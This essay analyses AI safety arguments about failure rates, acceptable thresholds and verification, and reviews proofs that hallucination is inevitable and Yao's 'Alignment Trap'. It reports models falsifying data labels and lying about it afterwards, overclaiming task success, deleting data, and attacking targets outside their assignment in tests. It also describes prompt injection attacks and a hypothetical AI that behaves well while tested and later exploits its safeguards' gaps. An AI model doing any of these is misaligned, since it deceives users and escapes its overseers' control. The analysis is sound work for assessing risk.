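# Nonzero error rates and acceptable error rates in AI safety arguments

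## Five different claims about failure

Arguments about AI safety often depend on how frequently a system does something it should not. A system's failure rate is how often a defined failure, such as deliberately telling a user something false, occurs over a given amount of use. Engineers do not expect that rate to be zero for any machine, including systems built on large language models (programs trained on text, which now also write code and operate other software). People disagree about how low the rate needs to be, whether it can be made that low, and whether anyone could tell. In debates about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, people easily shift from one of these questions to another.

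The sentence "this model will sometimes deceive its users" can be a claim about existence. A single deceived user then makes it true, however rarely deception happens. But "sometimes" can also mean "often enough to matter", as it does in "the brakes on this car sometimes fail". A speaker who means that should give at least a rough estimate of the rate and a reason for thinking it is too high.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that the company published with its model in September, provides evidence on both readings. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, gave the model a simulated research task, and in 17 of 10,000 runs it falsified data labels. When asked about it afterwards, the model sometimes repeated the falsehood to a human. These results establish that the failure occurs but show very little about ordinary use, since the model produced no false labels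 in 20,000 runs when Apollo's prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. OpenAI also tested for deception in coding, using tasks it had picked to provoke dishonesty, and it warns readers not to expect the same rates in production. Anthropic, a rival developer, reports that its Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with instructions to assert claims it knows to be false, but this comparison alone doesn't show how often it does so.

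### What the rate counts

Counting failures requires a definition of failure, which usually has to include severity, or how bad the harm is. The failure rate, p, is the number of failures per unit of exposure under stated conditions of use, where exposure is measured in requests, actions, hours, deployments or years. The threshold, τ (tau), is the highest rate of a given harm that a company, a regulator or a society treats as acceptable.

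Engineers define risk in much the same terms. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the guidance for authors of safety standards better known as Guide 51, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. So the risk from a system can fall while its failure rate stays constant, for example because people have started catching its mistakes before they cause harm.

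A failure rate can depend heavily on how severe a failure must be to count. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had GPT-6 Astra redo the final step of each in a simulation, and used a monitoring model to grade the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor raised 34 flags at grade 3 or above, a rate of 0.063% per task. It raised flags at grades 1 and 2, where a typical problem is overclaiming success, on 13.62% of tasks. Either figure could fairly be called the model's "misalignment rate", though the second is more than two hundred times the first.

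Conditions of use matter about as much. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether the same model would attack targets outside its assignment during simulated hacking challenges. The model did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A test rate carries over to deployment only if the test resembles deployment, and usually it does not. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most evaluations before release cover too little, use unrepresentative cases and are recognisable as tests, so they give limited evidence about how often a model will misbehave in deployment.

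Thresholds also have units. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. US aviation allows catastrophic failure conditions a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. For AI, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests a probability of catastrophe below, for example, 0.1% over a whole deployment window, with lower limits for worse catastrophes. The units must be converted before any of these thresholds can be compared with a per-request failure rate.

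### The claims and what follows from them

In the five claims below, p and τ have the same units, and b is a stated upper limit on p.

| Claim | In words | In symbols | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero | The failure has some chance of happening | p > 0 | One observed failure, or a proof |
| Bounded-rate | Under stated conditions it happens at most this often | p ≤ b | Representative measurement, or an argument from the design |
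| Acceptability | That rate is tolerable, given the harm and the benefits | b ≤ τ | A judgment about values and alternatives |
| Unreachability | No system that anyone could feasibly build is good enough | p > τ for every feasible system | An argument that covers all feasible designs |
| Unverifiability | The system may be good enough, but nobody could show it | No feasible evidence shows p ≤ τ | An argument about the limits of testing and analysis |

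A developer who wants to release a system needs both the bounded-rate claim and the acceptability claim. If p ≤ b and b ≤ τ, then p ≤ τ. Anthropic reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions contained a class of unwanted actions that Mythos 5.1 took to finish the user's task. This is a bounded-rate claim, and it states its unit of exposure. The bound is enough to show that the rate meets a threshold of one in a thousand completions, but not a threshold of one in a million. A regulator can declare one in a million tolerable without having looked at any system, so an acceptability claim alone doesn't show that a system meets the threshold.

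Unreachability implies the nonzero claim for every feasible system, because the threshold τ cannot be negative, so any error rate above it is also above zero. The nonzero claim implies unreachability only if τ is zero and the claim covers every feasible system. If p is one in a billion and τ is one in a million, for example, the system can fail, but p is a thousand times lower than it needs to be. Mathematical proofs that some errors are inevitable therefore support these arguments less than people expect, unless they also give a minimum error rate to compare with τ.

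Unreachability also entails unverifiability, since nobody can show that a system meets a threshold it doesn't meet. (A bad system can pass a test by luck, but that doesn't show it meets the threshold.) Here too the converse fails. Suppose a system never fails, but its developers can run only a thousand tests and have no other evidence, and the threshold is one failure in a billion. The system meets the threshold, but they cannot show that it does. Because its error rate is zero, the same case shows that unverifiability does not entail even the nonzero claim. Somebody who refuses to deploy anything without proof will act the same way whether a good system is impossible or only impossible to recognise, but better measurement could help only in the second situation.

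The nonzero claim also doesn't imply that a system's failure rate can't be verified. Suppose a simple program returns a wrong answer only when a random-number generator lands on one particular value out of a million. Anyone who reads the code can verify that its failure rate, though above zero, is below a threshold of one in a thousand.

Confidence, which is easy to confuse with the rate, is how sure someone is that a bounded-rate claim is true. In "at most one failure in a million, with 95% confidence", one in a million is the bound on the failure rate and 95% is the confidence in that bound. A clean test result should raise confidence in some bound, though it cannot refute the nonzero claim. On the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model went beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases" on a hard or impossible task. In the system card, OpenAI cautions that an observed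 attack rate of zero does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings. Both statements are fine, but the one on the launch page is much easier to misread.

### From "not zero" to "too high", and from "nothing is zero" to "low enough"

Skipping these steps leads to two mistakes. One is to conclude that a system's failure rate is too high because it is not zero. The other is to conclude that the rate is low enough because nothing has a failure rate of zero. These opposite conclusions start from nearly the same premise, which suggests that the premise supports neither. Justifying either conclusion requires an estimate of p and a value for τ.

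In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found something close to the first mistake among AI companies. In deciding which model capabilities should trigger extra precautions, the companies seemed to focus more on whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm than on how likely that harm was. The researchers warned that this can make the limits too strict, since other things may prevent the harm, such as malicious actors having no access to the model.

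Both inferences are inconsistent with the standards definition of safety. Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO/IEC (1990) defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", but little has changed, since "tolerable" and "acceptable" are synonyms in the newer edition. On this definition, a system is safe if its risk is at or below the threshold. Anyone who argues that no AI system can be safe because none is perfect has switched to another common meaning of the word. ISO/IEC acknowledges that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, but calls this a misunderstanding. It advises against using the adjective where it adds nothing, and prefers terms such as "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

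Guide 51 states that all products and systems carry some residual risk, and its next sentence requires that risk to be reduced to a tolerable level. Someone who quoted only the first sentence could use it to excuse a system on the ground that nothing is perfect. ISO/IEC adds that the tolerable level needs review as technology improves, so an error rate that was once good enough may stop being so. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in an online vocabulary of technical terms, notes that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case".

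Harold Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969) uses the name "nirvana approach" for comparing an existing, imperfect arrangement with an ideal one. Demsetz was criticizing the method of Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free enterprise would invest too little in invention and that government or some other non-profit body would need to finance it. Demsetz objected that nobody can learn whether government would do better by examining only the market, and he wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other. The label "nirvana fallacy" came later, as the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) explains. One of Demsetz's illustrations was that mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up costs too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that. Some failures in a machine may likewise not be worth the expense of removing.

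According to *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech by a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Demsetz considered an ideal useful as a standard for judging which practical alternative comes closest to it. Zero failures can serve as such a standard for AI.

The accusation of nirvana thinking does not always apply, though. Leaving a system switched off is a real option, and it would then deceive nobody. A person who opposes deployment because the failure rate is above zero may therefore be comparing two real options. An answer to that person has to address the benefits lost by not deploying the system and what people would use instead, which might well fail more often.

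### One in a million

The risk from a given failure rate depends on how many requests are made. Suppose a model fails once in every million requests. At a billion requests a day, it fails about 1,000 times a day. Someone who sends 1,000 requests has about a 0.1% chance of getting at least one failure, and someone who relies on the model for a single decision has a one-in-a-million chance.

The middle figure comes from a formula. If each request fails with probability p, it goes through without failure with probability 1 − p. If the requests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, then all n of them go through with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

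1 − (1 − p)^n.

When n × p is small, the chance of at least one failure is close to n × p, so a thousand requests with a one-in-a-million failure rate carry a chance of about one in a thousand. The approximation gets worse as n × p grows. At a million requests, n × p equals 1, but the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. At OpenAI's rate of 0.063% of coding tasks, a team that hands over 1,000 similar tasks has about a 47% chance of at least one flag at grade 3 or above.

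The formula for the chance of at least one failure holds only if failures are independent, while the expected number of failures, n × p, is the same either way. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a shared defect makes the model fail on all thousand requests, and otherwise it fails on none. Each request still has a one-in-a-million failure rate, and the expected number of failures is still a thousandth. But the chance of seeing any failure drops from 0.1% to one in a million, and if the defect does occur, all thousand requests fail at once. Copies of one model can easily fail in the same way on similar inputs, so clustered failures deserve more concern than the formula suggests.

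Some requests are also more likely to cause a failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own probability, the share of sampled answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour. The chance of at least one failure over n queries is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which reduces to the simpler formula when all the probabilities are equal. The researchers found that many queries have small but nonzero probabilities, and that a model can sometimes comply with a request for dangerous instructions that it usually refuses. A few queries often account for much of the risk. An average of one in a million might mean that every request carries the same tiny risk, or that one query in a million fails every time. In the second case, a user who finds that query and keeps sending it has a failure rate of 100%.

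The same arithmetic can be used to convert a limit on risk over a whole deployment into a limit per request. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a deployment window. If the window contains a billion independent requests and any single failure would be the catastrophe, p can be at most about one in a trillion per request. A rate of one in a million is a million times too high.

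## What proofs of inevitable error show

A limit such as one failure in a trillion requests rules out a system only if the system fails more often than that. Several mathematical results seem to show that language models must fail more often than such a limit allows. Most of these results concern hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible falsehood. The papers have similar titles but reach quite different conclusions. Some prove only that errors exist, some prove a minimum error rate for one kind of model, and some prove that checking a system is computationally hard, without addressing its error rate.

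Most language models give every string of text some positive probability, including false strings, so they can always produce a falsehood. Showing that errors are possible therefore hardly requires a theorem. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) makes this point in one sentence, then turns to how often errors occur.

### Infinitely many errors

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a more general existence proof. It treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that takes any string of text and always stops with an output. The truth is another function, f, which gives the one correct output for each input. A model counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

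The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which each stage of a model's training is a separate entry. The possible inputs are numbered in the same way. The function f, which gives the correct answer to each input, is then defined so that its answer to input 0 differs from model 0's output, its answer to input 1 differs from model 1's output, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input.

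Every model is wrong infinitely often if the correct answer to each input n differs from the outputs of models 0 to n on that input. For input 7, such an answer exists because models 0 to 7 give at most eight different outputs and there are infinitely many strings to choose from. Model 7 is then wrong on input 7 and on every input after it.

No architecture, training method or quantity of data avoids this result. But the proof builds f to contradict the models. The answer to input 7 counts as correct only because it differs from the answers of eight models, and the proof doesn't show that the truth about medicine or French history is a function of that kind. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they list some real tasks that models can't do. A model limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) can't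 write out all the strings of n letters in a two-letter alphabet, because there are 2^n of them. No program can determine in every case whether one statement follows from others in first-order logic. So any given model is certain to get some questions wrong if it always answers. The theorem can't be used to estimate how often people ask those questions, because it contains no probabilities.

Xu and colleagues draw a practical conclusion that is much stronger than their theorem. They write that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, knowledge bases and human control, and they call this a direct corollary. It doesn't follow, because the theorem shows only that the error rate is above zero, and they give no estimate of the rate to show that it is too high. They remark that errors in decisions about human life are very likely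 to be unacceptable, which is a reasonable value judgment but doesn't establish how many such errors there would be.

They also allow two exceptions. A model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and the theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database or a calculator, because that model learns about f from something other than its training examples. ChatGPT was already using such tools when they wrote the paper.

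### How infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, put the probabilities back in. They define the hallucination probability of a model h as

HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S)),

where S is an input drawn at random from some distribution, h(S) is the model's output and F₀(S) is the set of acceptable outputs for that input. This is a failure rate whose unit of exposure is one request, and the distribution of inputs supplies the conditions of use. Unlike f, F₀ allows a question to have several good answers.

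They prove that there is a training procedure that, given enough correct training data, can push this probability below any positive number, whatever the truth is and however the inputs are distributed. The guarantee is probabilistic because an unlucky draw of training examples could still produce a bad model, but more data can make that as unlikely as one wants.

In the same paper they prove a slightly stronger version of the diagonal theorem, in which there is a single truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a very small probability. Suppose a random process picks 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. There are infinitely many numbers from 30 upwards, but the chance of drawing one of them is 1/2^30, or a little under one in a billion. Very long inputs to a language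 model are similarly rare, so a model could be wrong about every question longer than a million pages and hardly any user would find out.

The procedure behind the positive theorem is very simple. It stores every question in the training data in a table with its answer. It repeats the stored answer when a user asks one of those questions and returns an empty string otherwise. Because there are only finitely many questions below any given length, a table built from enough examples will cover nearly all of the short questions that people actually ask. Long questions contribute little to the error rate because they seldom come up. Suzuki and colleagues use the procedure only for the proof and don't suggest that anybody should build it.

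The table would also be impractically large, because the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of twenty characters, and the table may need to hold a large share of them. The proof also assumes that the training data contains no wrong answers, though Suzuki and colleagues say it would essentially be enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable.

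Suzuki and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about language, no algorithm can avoid needing exponential amounts of data. For any algorithm with too little data, there is some truth and some distribution of inputs on which its expected error rate is at least one half. Real models do better because they can learn regularities in language, which Suzuki and colleagues deliberately leave out of the theorem.

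The positive result shows that diagonalisation doesn't rule out a model with a negligible error rate, but it doesn't show that anyone can feasibly build one. If hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, as Suzuki and colleagues conclude, and people can work on both.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, disagrees with both papers. He responds to the diagonal argument by pointing out that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are finitely many of them and a training set could in theory contain them all. He objects to Suzuki and colleagues' argument because the questions a model is given in future need not resemble the ones it trained on. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed every day and concludes that it always will be, until the farmer kills it.

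Bowen Xu separates errors of memory, where a model contradicts something in its training data, from errors of generalisation, where it extends a pattern to a new case and gets it wrong. Developers can in principle correct all the errors of memory. He thinks errors of generalisation are inevitable in an open world, and that a second model trained to detect them would make the same kind of error, since it has to generalise too. He also doesn't want models to say "I don't know" whenever a question is new. For example, a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to double 1.

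This is a fair objection to the word "negligible". A bounded-rate claim holds only under stated conditions, and the theorem's main condition is that the distribution of inputs stays the same after training. But the open-world argument doesn't give an error rate either. The future may differ from the past a little or a lot, and a model that generalises well might be wrong about new cases one time in ten or one time in a million. The argument gives a reason to doubt that a measured error rate will last, but it doesn't show that the rate is high.

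### A floor for base models

The theorem that comes closest to supporting an unreachability claim is about base models, which have been trained only to predict text from a large corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate for these models by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the presumably easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

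Any language model can do the second task after a fashion. Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible statements that are errors. Show the model a statement which is, with equal chances, either a valid one from the training distribution or an error picked at random from E. Count the model as judging it valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of wrong judgments is the misclassification rate, and the bound is

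error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is a rough measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid with their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it trains the model to match that distribution.

For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003 if we ignore statements like "I don't know". If the model misjudges 10% of birthday statements and δ is 0.01, its error rate when generating such statements is at least 0.2 − 0.003 − 0.01, or nearly 19%.

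Another version of the result is easier to use and applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is because the share of facts that appear once indicates how many the corpus has missed. Roughly 20% of the next birthdays from the same source will be new, and the model can't work out a person's birthday from other people's.

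A claim that a threshold is unreachable needs a number like this. A base model with a 20% error floor on birthdays cannot meet a threshold of one error in a thousand statements about them, however carefully its developers tune it to the same data. But the floor depends on the kind of fact, and it can be very low for other kinds. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper, notes that models rarely get country capitals wrong because every capital appears many times in the training data. Correct spellings also appear there many times.

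Under its weaker assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's original bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually implies nothing, so it didn't rule out that a big enough corpus could remove the floor on errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data, and prove that a model which innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate. As long as the model keeps innovating, neither more data alone nor giving up calibration prevents this.

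The proof relies on an assumption from Kalai and Vempala that, given the training data, every statement the model hasn't seen is equally likely to be true. This is roughly right for strangers' birthdays but quite wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly produce a sum that nobody has ever written down. A theorem with this assumption therefore reveals less about models that can infer more.

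### Declining to answer

A model can also avoid errors by outputting only "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from an error-free corpus. Kalai and colleagues mention both cases, and their lower bound on the error rate accounts for them by subtracting δ. Suppose that "I don't know" makes up 1% of the training text. A model that says nothing else gives it a probability of 1, compared with 0.01 in the corpus, so δ is 0.99. The model also misjudges the other 99% of valid statements, and since valid statements are half of the test, its misclassification rate is 0.495. The lower bound is therefore twice 0.495 minus 0.99, which is zero.

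Useful models fall somewhere between never answering and always guessing, and training after the base stage can move them within that range. Kalai and colleagues write in the 2026 version that such models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain. This is consistent with the paper's lower bounds because those apply to base models, and OpenAI's users get models with further training.

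The effect can be large. On a test of short factual questions, two of the company's models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 24% and 22% correctly. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%, almost entirely because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of them, while o4-mini declined 1%. A scoreboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini slightly higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

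Kalai and colleagues blame such scoreboards for much of the hallucination that remains after further training. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank, guessing is always better. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced correct answers.

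The inevitability of error also leaves much of the difference between the scores of OpenAI's two models unexplained. o4-mini guessed on about 99% of the questions it failed to answer correctly and abstained on the rest, while gpt-5-thinking-mini guessed on about 33%.

The diagonal theorem applies to both models because both are computable functions. It is as consistent with a rate of 33% as with one of 99%, so it explains neither figure. The threefold difference must come from how OpenAI built and trained the two models. The theorem also doesn't help predict whether the next model could get from 33% to 0.33%.

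Abstention is a limited remedy. A system that abstains withholds some answers that would have been correct, and in some jobs, not answering is a failure. A fire alarm, for example, has to either ring or not ring, even when its sensor readings are ambiguous.

### "The Alignment Trap"

The results so far are about false statements. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the much broader claim that alignment by machine learning is impossible, and that five independent lines of proof confirm this. The part most relevant to failure rates is about verification. Yao argues that society will demand ever lower failure rates as AI systems become more capable, because they can do more damage. Capable systems would need a failure rate of about one in a billion, and verifying a rate that low is computationally intractable. Yao concludes that nobody can show that a capable system is safe enough.

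The premise about rising demands uses a tool from risk analysis, the F-N curve, which sets a lower tolerable frequency F for accidents that kill a larger number N of people. Yao concludes that the tolerable error rate goes to zero as capability grows without limit. The rate plausibly should fall, but the theorem assumes only that it keeps falling, and a quantity can fall forever without getting below one in a trillion. The proof relies on the stronger, unstated assumption that the rate goes all the way to zero. An F-N curve doesn't support that assumption for any finite number of deaths, since it still allows a tiny positive frequency.

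The premise about intractability starts from a sound result. A logical formula with k true-or-false variables is a tautology if it is true under all 2^k combinations of their values. For any such formula, one can build a system that reads k bits of input as values for the variables, then acts safely if the formula is true and unsafely if it is false. This system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology, so a fast general method for verifying perfect safety would also be a fast method for recognising tautologies, which is a coNP-complete problem. Computer scientists know of no polynomial-time algorithm for any coNP-complete problem, and none exists unless P = NP, which most of them have long doubted.

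Yao's summary for general readers adds that such a check could take longer than the age of the universe, which doesn't follow from coNP-completeness alone. Even if no polynomial-time algorithm exists, there could be one that is slower than polynomial but still much faster than trying all 2^k combinations. Such an algorithm might be too slow to be useful, but a claim about exponential running times needs a separate argument.

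### From zero errors to one in a billion

The hardness shown so far is for perfect safety, which hardly anyone demands. Yao extends it to systems that are allowed to fail occasionally, but only when the permitted failure rate is below the smallest nonzero rate the system could have. With k bits of input and all inputs equally likely, a single bad input gives a failure rate of 1/2^k. If the permitted rate is lower than that, the system can meet it only by never failing, so the proof for perfect safety still applies.

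One in a billion is below 1/2^k only if k is at most 29, and 29 bits is less than four characters of ordinary text. An input of 29 bits has about 537 million possible values, and a computer can try them all on a system as simple as the one in the proof. At 30 bits or more, where trying every input gradually becomes impossible, the proof no longer covers a limit of one in a billion. Yao reverses this by writing that one in a billion falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

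The argument can be repaired by giving the system enough known failures to put its failure rate exactly at one in a billion, or as close below as the number of inputs permits, and hiding the tautology puzzle among its other inputs. The system then exceeds the limit only if the formula has a false case, so deciding whether it exceeds the limit is as hard as before. But the verifier now has to distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from one that is higher by a single input out of 2^k, and no regulator needs that distinction.

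Yao also has a general theorem meant to extend any impossibility result from zero error to small error. It is meant to show that safe systems occupy no volume in the space of possible systems, as a line occupies no area on a page. The proof requires the systems that meet a loose error limit to be a subset of those that meet a strict one, but the reverse is true, since any system that meets the strict limit also meets the loose one. Yao's own experiment is also evidence against the claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple systems, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If such systems occupied no volume, the sample should have contained none.

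The one-in-a-billion figure also has a problem with units. Yao gives it as the tolerance for high-stakes uses such as aviation, where the limit for catastrophic failures is per flight-hour, but then applies it per decision. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second would make a billion in 11.6 days, so Yao predicts a catastrophe that often, or about 31 a year. If every error were a catastrophe, such a system could fail no more than once in 3.6 million billion decisions to match the aviation limit, so one in a billion per decision would be much too lax.

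But Yao's definitions count any harmful output as an error and reserve "catastrophe" for harm above a critical level, a difference the calculation doesn't account for. If one error in a million were catastrophic, the same system would cause a catastrophe about once in 32,000 years. The conclusion depends entirely on the share of errors that are catastrophic, which is unknown.

### Checking every input and sampling some

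Exact verification, the task in Yao's theorems, means establishing with certainty which side of a limit a system is on. Sampling means running the system on randomly chosen inputs and counting the failures. If a system fails on more than a share b of inputs, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is less than (1 − b)^n, so many runs without a failure are evidence that the rate is below b. The number of runs needed depends on b and the desired confidence (if b is one in a billion, it is in the billions). It doesn't depend on the length of the inputs, so sampling avoids the 2^k that makes exact verification so hard.

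One of Yao's other proofs unintentionally illustrates the difference. It describes a system that contains a secret key and behaves catastrophically whenever a scrambling function using that key gives a certain result. Yao argues that finding a bad input would require breaking the cryptography, which would take an exponential amount of computation. But the system is designed to fail on about half of all inputs, so testing ten random inputs would expose it 99.9% of the time without breaking the cryptography.

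Another theorem in the paper is that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and fails on another input. This is a good reason not to publish the test questions in advance. The theorem is much less of a problem for a tester who draws inputs at random after the developers finish the system. A system that fails on only one of the 2^k possible inputs would probably pass, but its failure rate on random inputs really is tiny.

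Sampling cannot provide certainty, and it requires test inputs that resemble those the system will meet in use. In a reply to critics, Yao challenges this requirement. Yao grants that people tolerate bad worst cases in ordinary software because the average case is usually fine, but argues that a highly capable system with the wrong goals would search for the edge cases its safeguards miss. Such a system might also behave well during testing and change afterwards, so that every deployment becomes a worst case.

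A bound on the failure rate over random inputs gives no protection once somebody, or the system itself, chooses the inputs. This somewhat weakens arguments that rely on sampling, but it matters less for the theorems about hardness. In the tautology construction, a system that wanted to misbehave would have to find the one bad input among 2^k, which is as hard for the system as for the inspector. If the system had a quick way to find it, an inspector could use the same method. The exception is a system that holds a secret the inspector lacks. If Yao's system with the hidden key had failed on one input in a trillion trillion instead of one in two, random testing would almost certainly have missed the fault, but anyone with the key could have triggered it at will.

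## When a small rate is still too high

A very small failure rate can still be too high if the system runs so often that rare failures become regular, if many copies fail together, if nobody can repair the damage, or if somebody can pick the inputs on which it fails, as with a fault that only the holder of a secret key can trigger. People who object to a small rate need to show that at least one of these conditions holds for the system in question.

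### Volume

Clymer and colleagues give the example of a brake cable that fails too rarely to snap in testing, but will eventually snap in somebody's car once enough are sold. If one cable in 100,000 snaps each year, a year-long test of 100 cars has a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. But among ten million cars, about 100 cables will snap every year.

Language models are typically tested on hundreds or thousands of queries but process billions a day once deployed, as Jones and colleagues point out. They found that the failure probability of the query most likely to cause a failure rises predictably with the number of queries, so a developer can estimate it for batches much larger than any it has tested. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast this probability for a batch of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

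The argument from volume works only if the threshold limits total harm. If the threshold is a limit per use, volume makes no difference, just as a surgeon's complication rate is no worse because other surgeons also operate. Benefits usually grow with volume too. Suppose a translation program garbles one sentence in 10,000, and each garbled sentence wastes a minute. At a billion sentences a day, the errors waste nearly 1,700 hours, but people also get a billion translations. Volume matters most when the goal is to prevent even a single failure, such as giving a terrorist working instructions for a weapon.

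Engineers can also keep a rare failure from doing harm. For a car, Clymer and colleagues suggest a separate brake system for each wheel, so the driver can still stop unless all of them fail at once. If each of four brakes has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing on a given journey, and the failures are independent, all four fail on one journey in 10^20.

### Selection

A low average failure rate offers little protection when attackers choose the inputs. The standard example for language models is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or other text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's.

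According to two publications from December 2025, defences against prompt injection will probably never be perfect. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, about a web browser with a built-in AI agent, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C gives a reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database can keep commands separate from the data they act on, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between them.

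Neither OpenAI nor David C rules out using such systems. OpenAI expects to reduce the real-world risk by finding attacks before outsiders do and training its models to resist them. David C advises that a language model may not be suitable for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This reasoning is sound because it compares the remaining risk with what the system can tolerate.

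Security specialists took much the same view in 2026. In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In August, OWASP still ranked it the most dangerous threat to applications built on language models (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

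Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, is less willing to accept an imperfect defence. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

How well a defence that blocks 99% of attacks protects users depends on what the attacker has to spend. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 attempts give more than 99%. At one cent per attempt, a success costs a dollar on average. If the defender cuts the success rate to one in a million, a success costs $10,000 on average, which would deter an attacker hoping to steal $50 but not one hoping to steal $5 million. A 99% defence is weaker if the 1% consists of particular messages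 that always work, because an attacker can reuse one of them against every user.

Newer models are much harder to fool. In a public challenge that Willison described in June 2026, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an email assistant, and all failed. In a test that Anthropic commissioned that summer, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of its models running in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its programming agent. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that worked 80% of the time on auto mode with one of the same models. His result shows how little we can learn about the worst case from an average, although the attack wasn't strictly prompt injection, since the model did not follow any planted instructions. The 720 attempts covered 72 scenarios that the testers had prepared, while Rehberger was free to look for whatever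 worked.

Being able to choose the inputs doesn't help an attacker if no input causes a failure. Willison's example is the parameterised query, which sends a database its command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Willison argues that this fix works every time if programmers apply it correctly, contrary to the claim that no security fix does. If they make a mistake, they can correct it and be fully protected again.

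A defender can also limit the number of attempts. A random guess at a four-digit phone PIN has a one-in-10,000 chance of being right. A thief with unlimited guesses would still get in, but a thief limited to ten has a 0.1% chance. Clymer and colleagues suggest a similar limit for people who try to get around a model's safeguards, locking them out for longer after each failed attempt that the developer detects.

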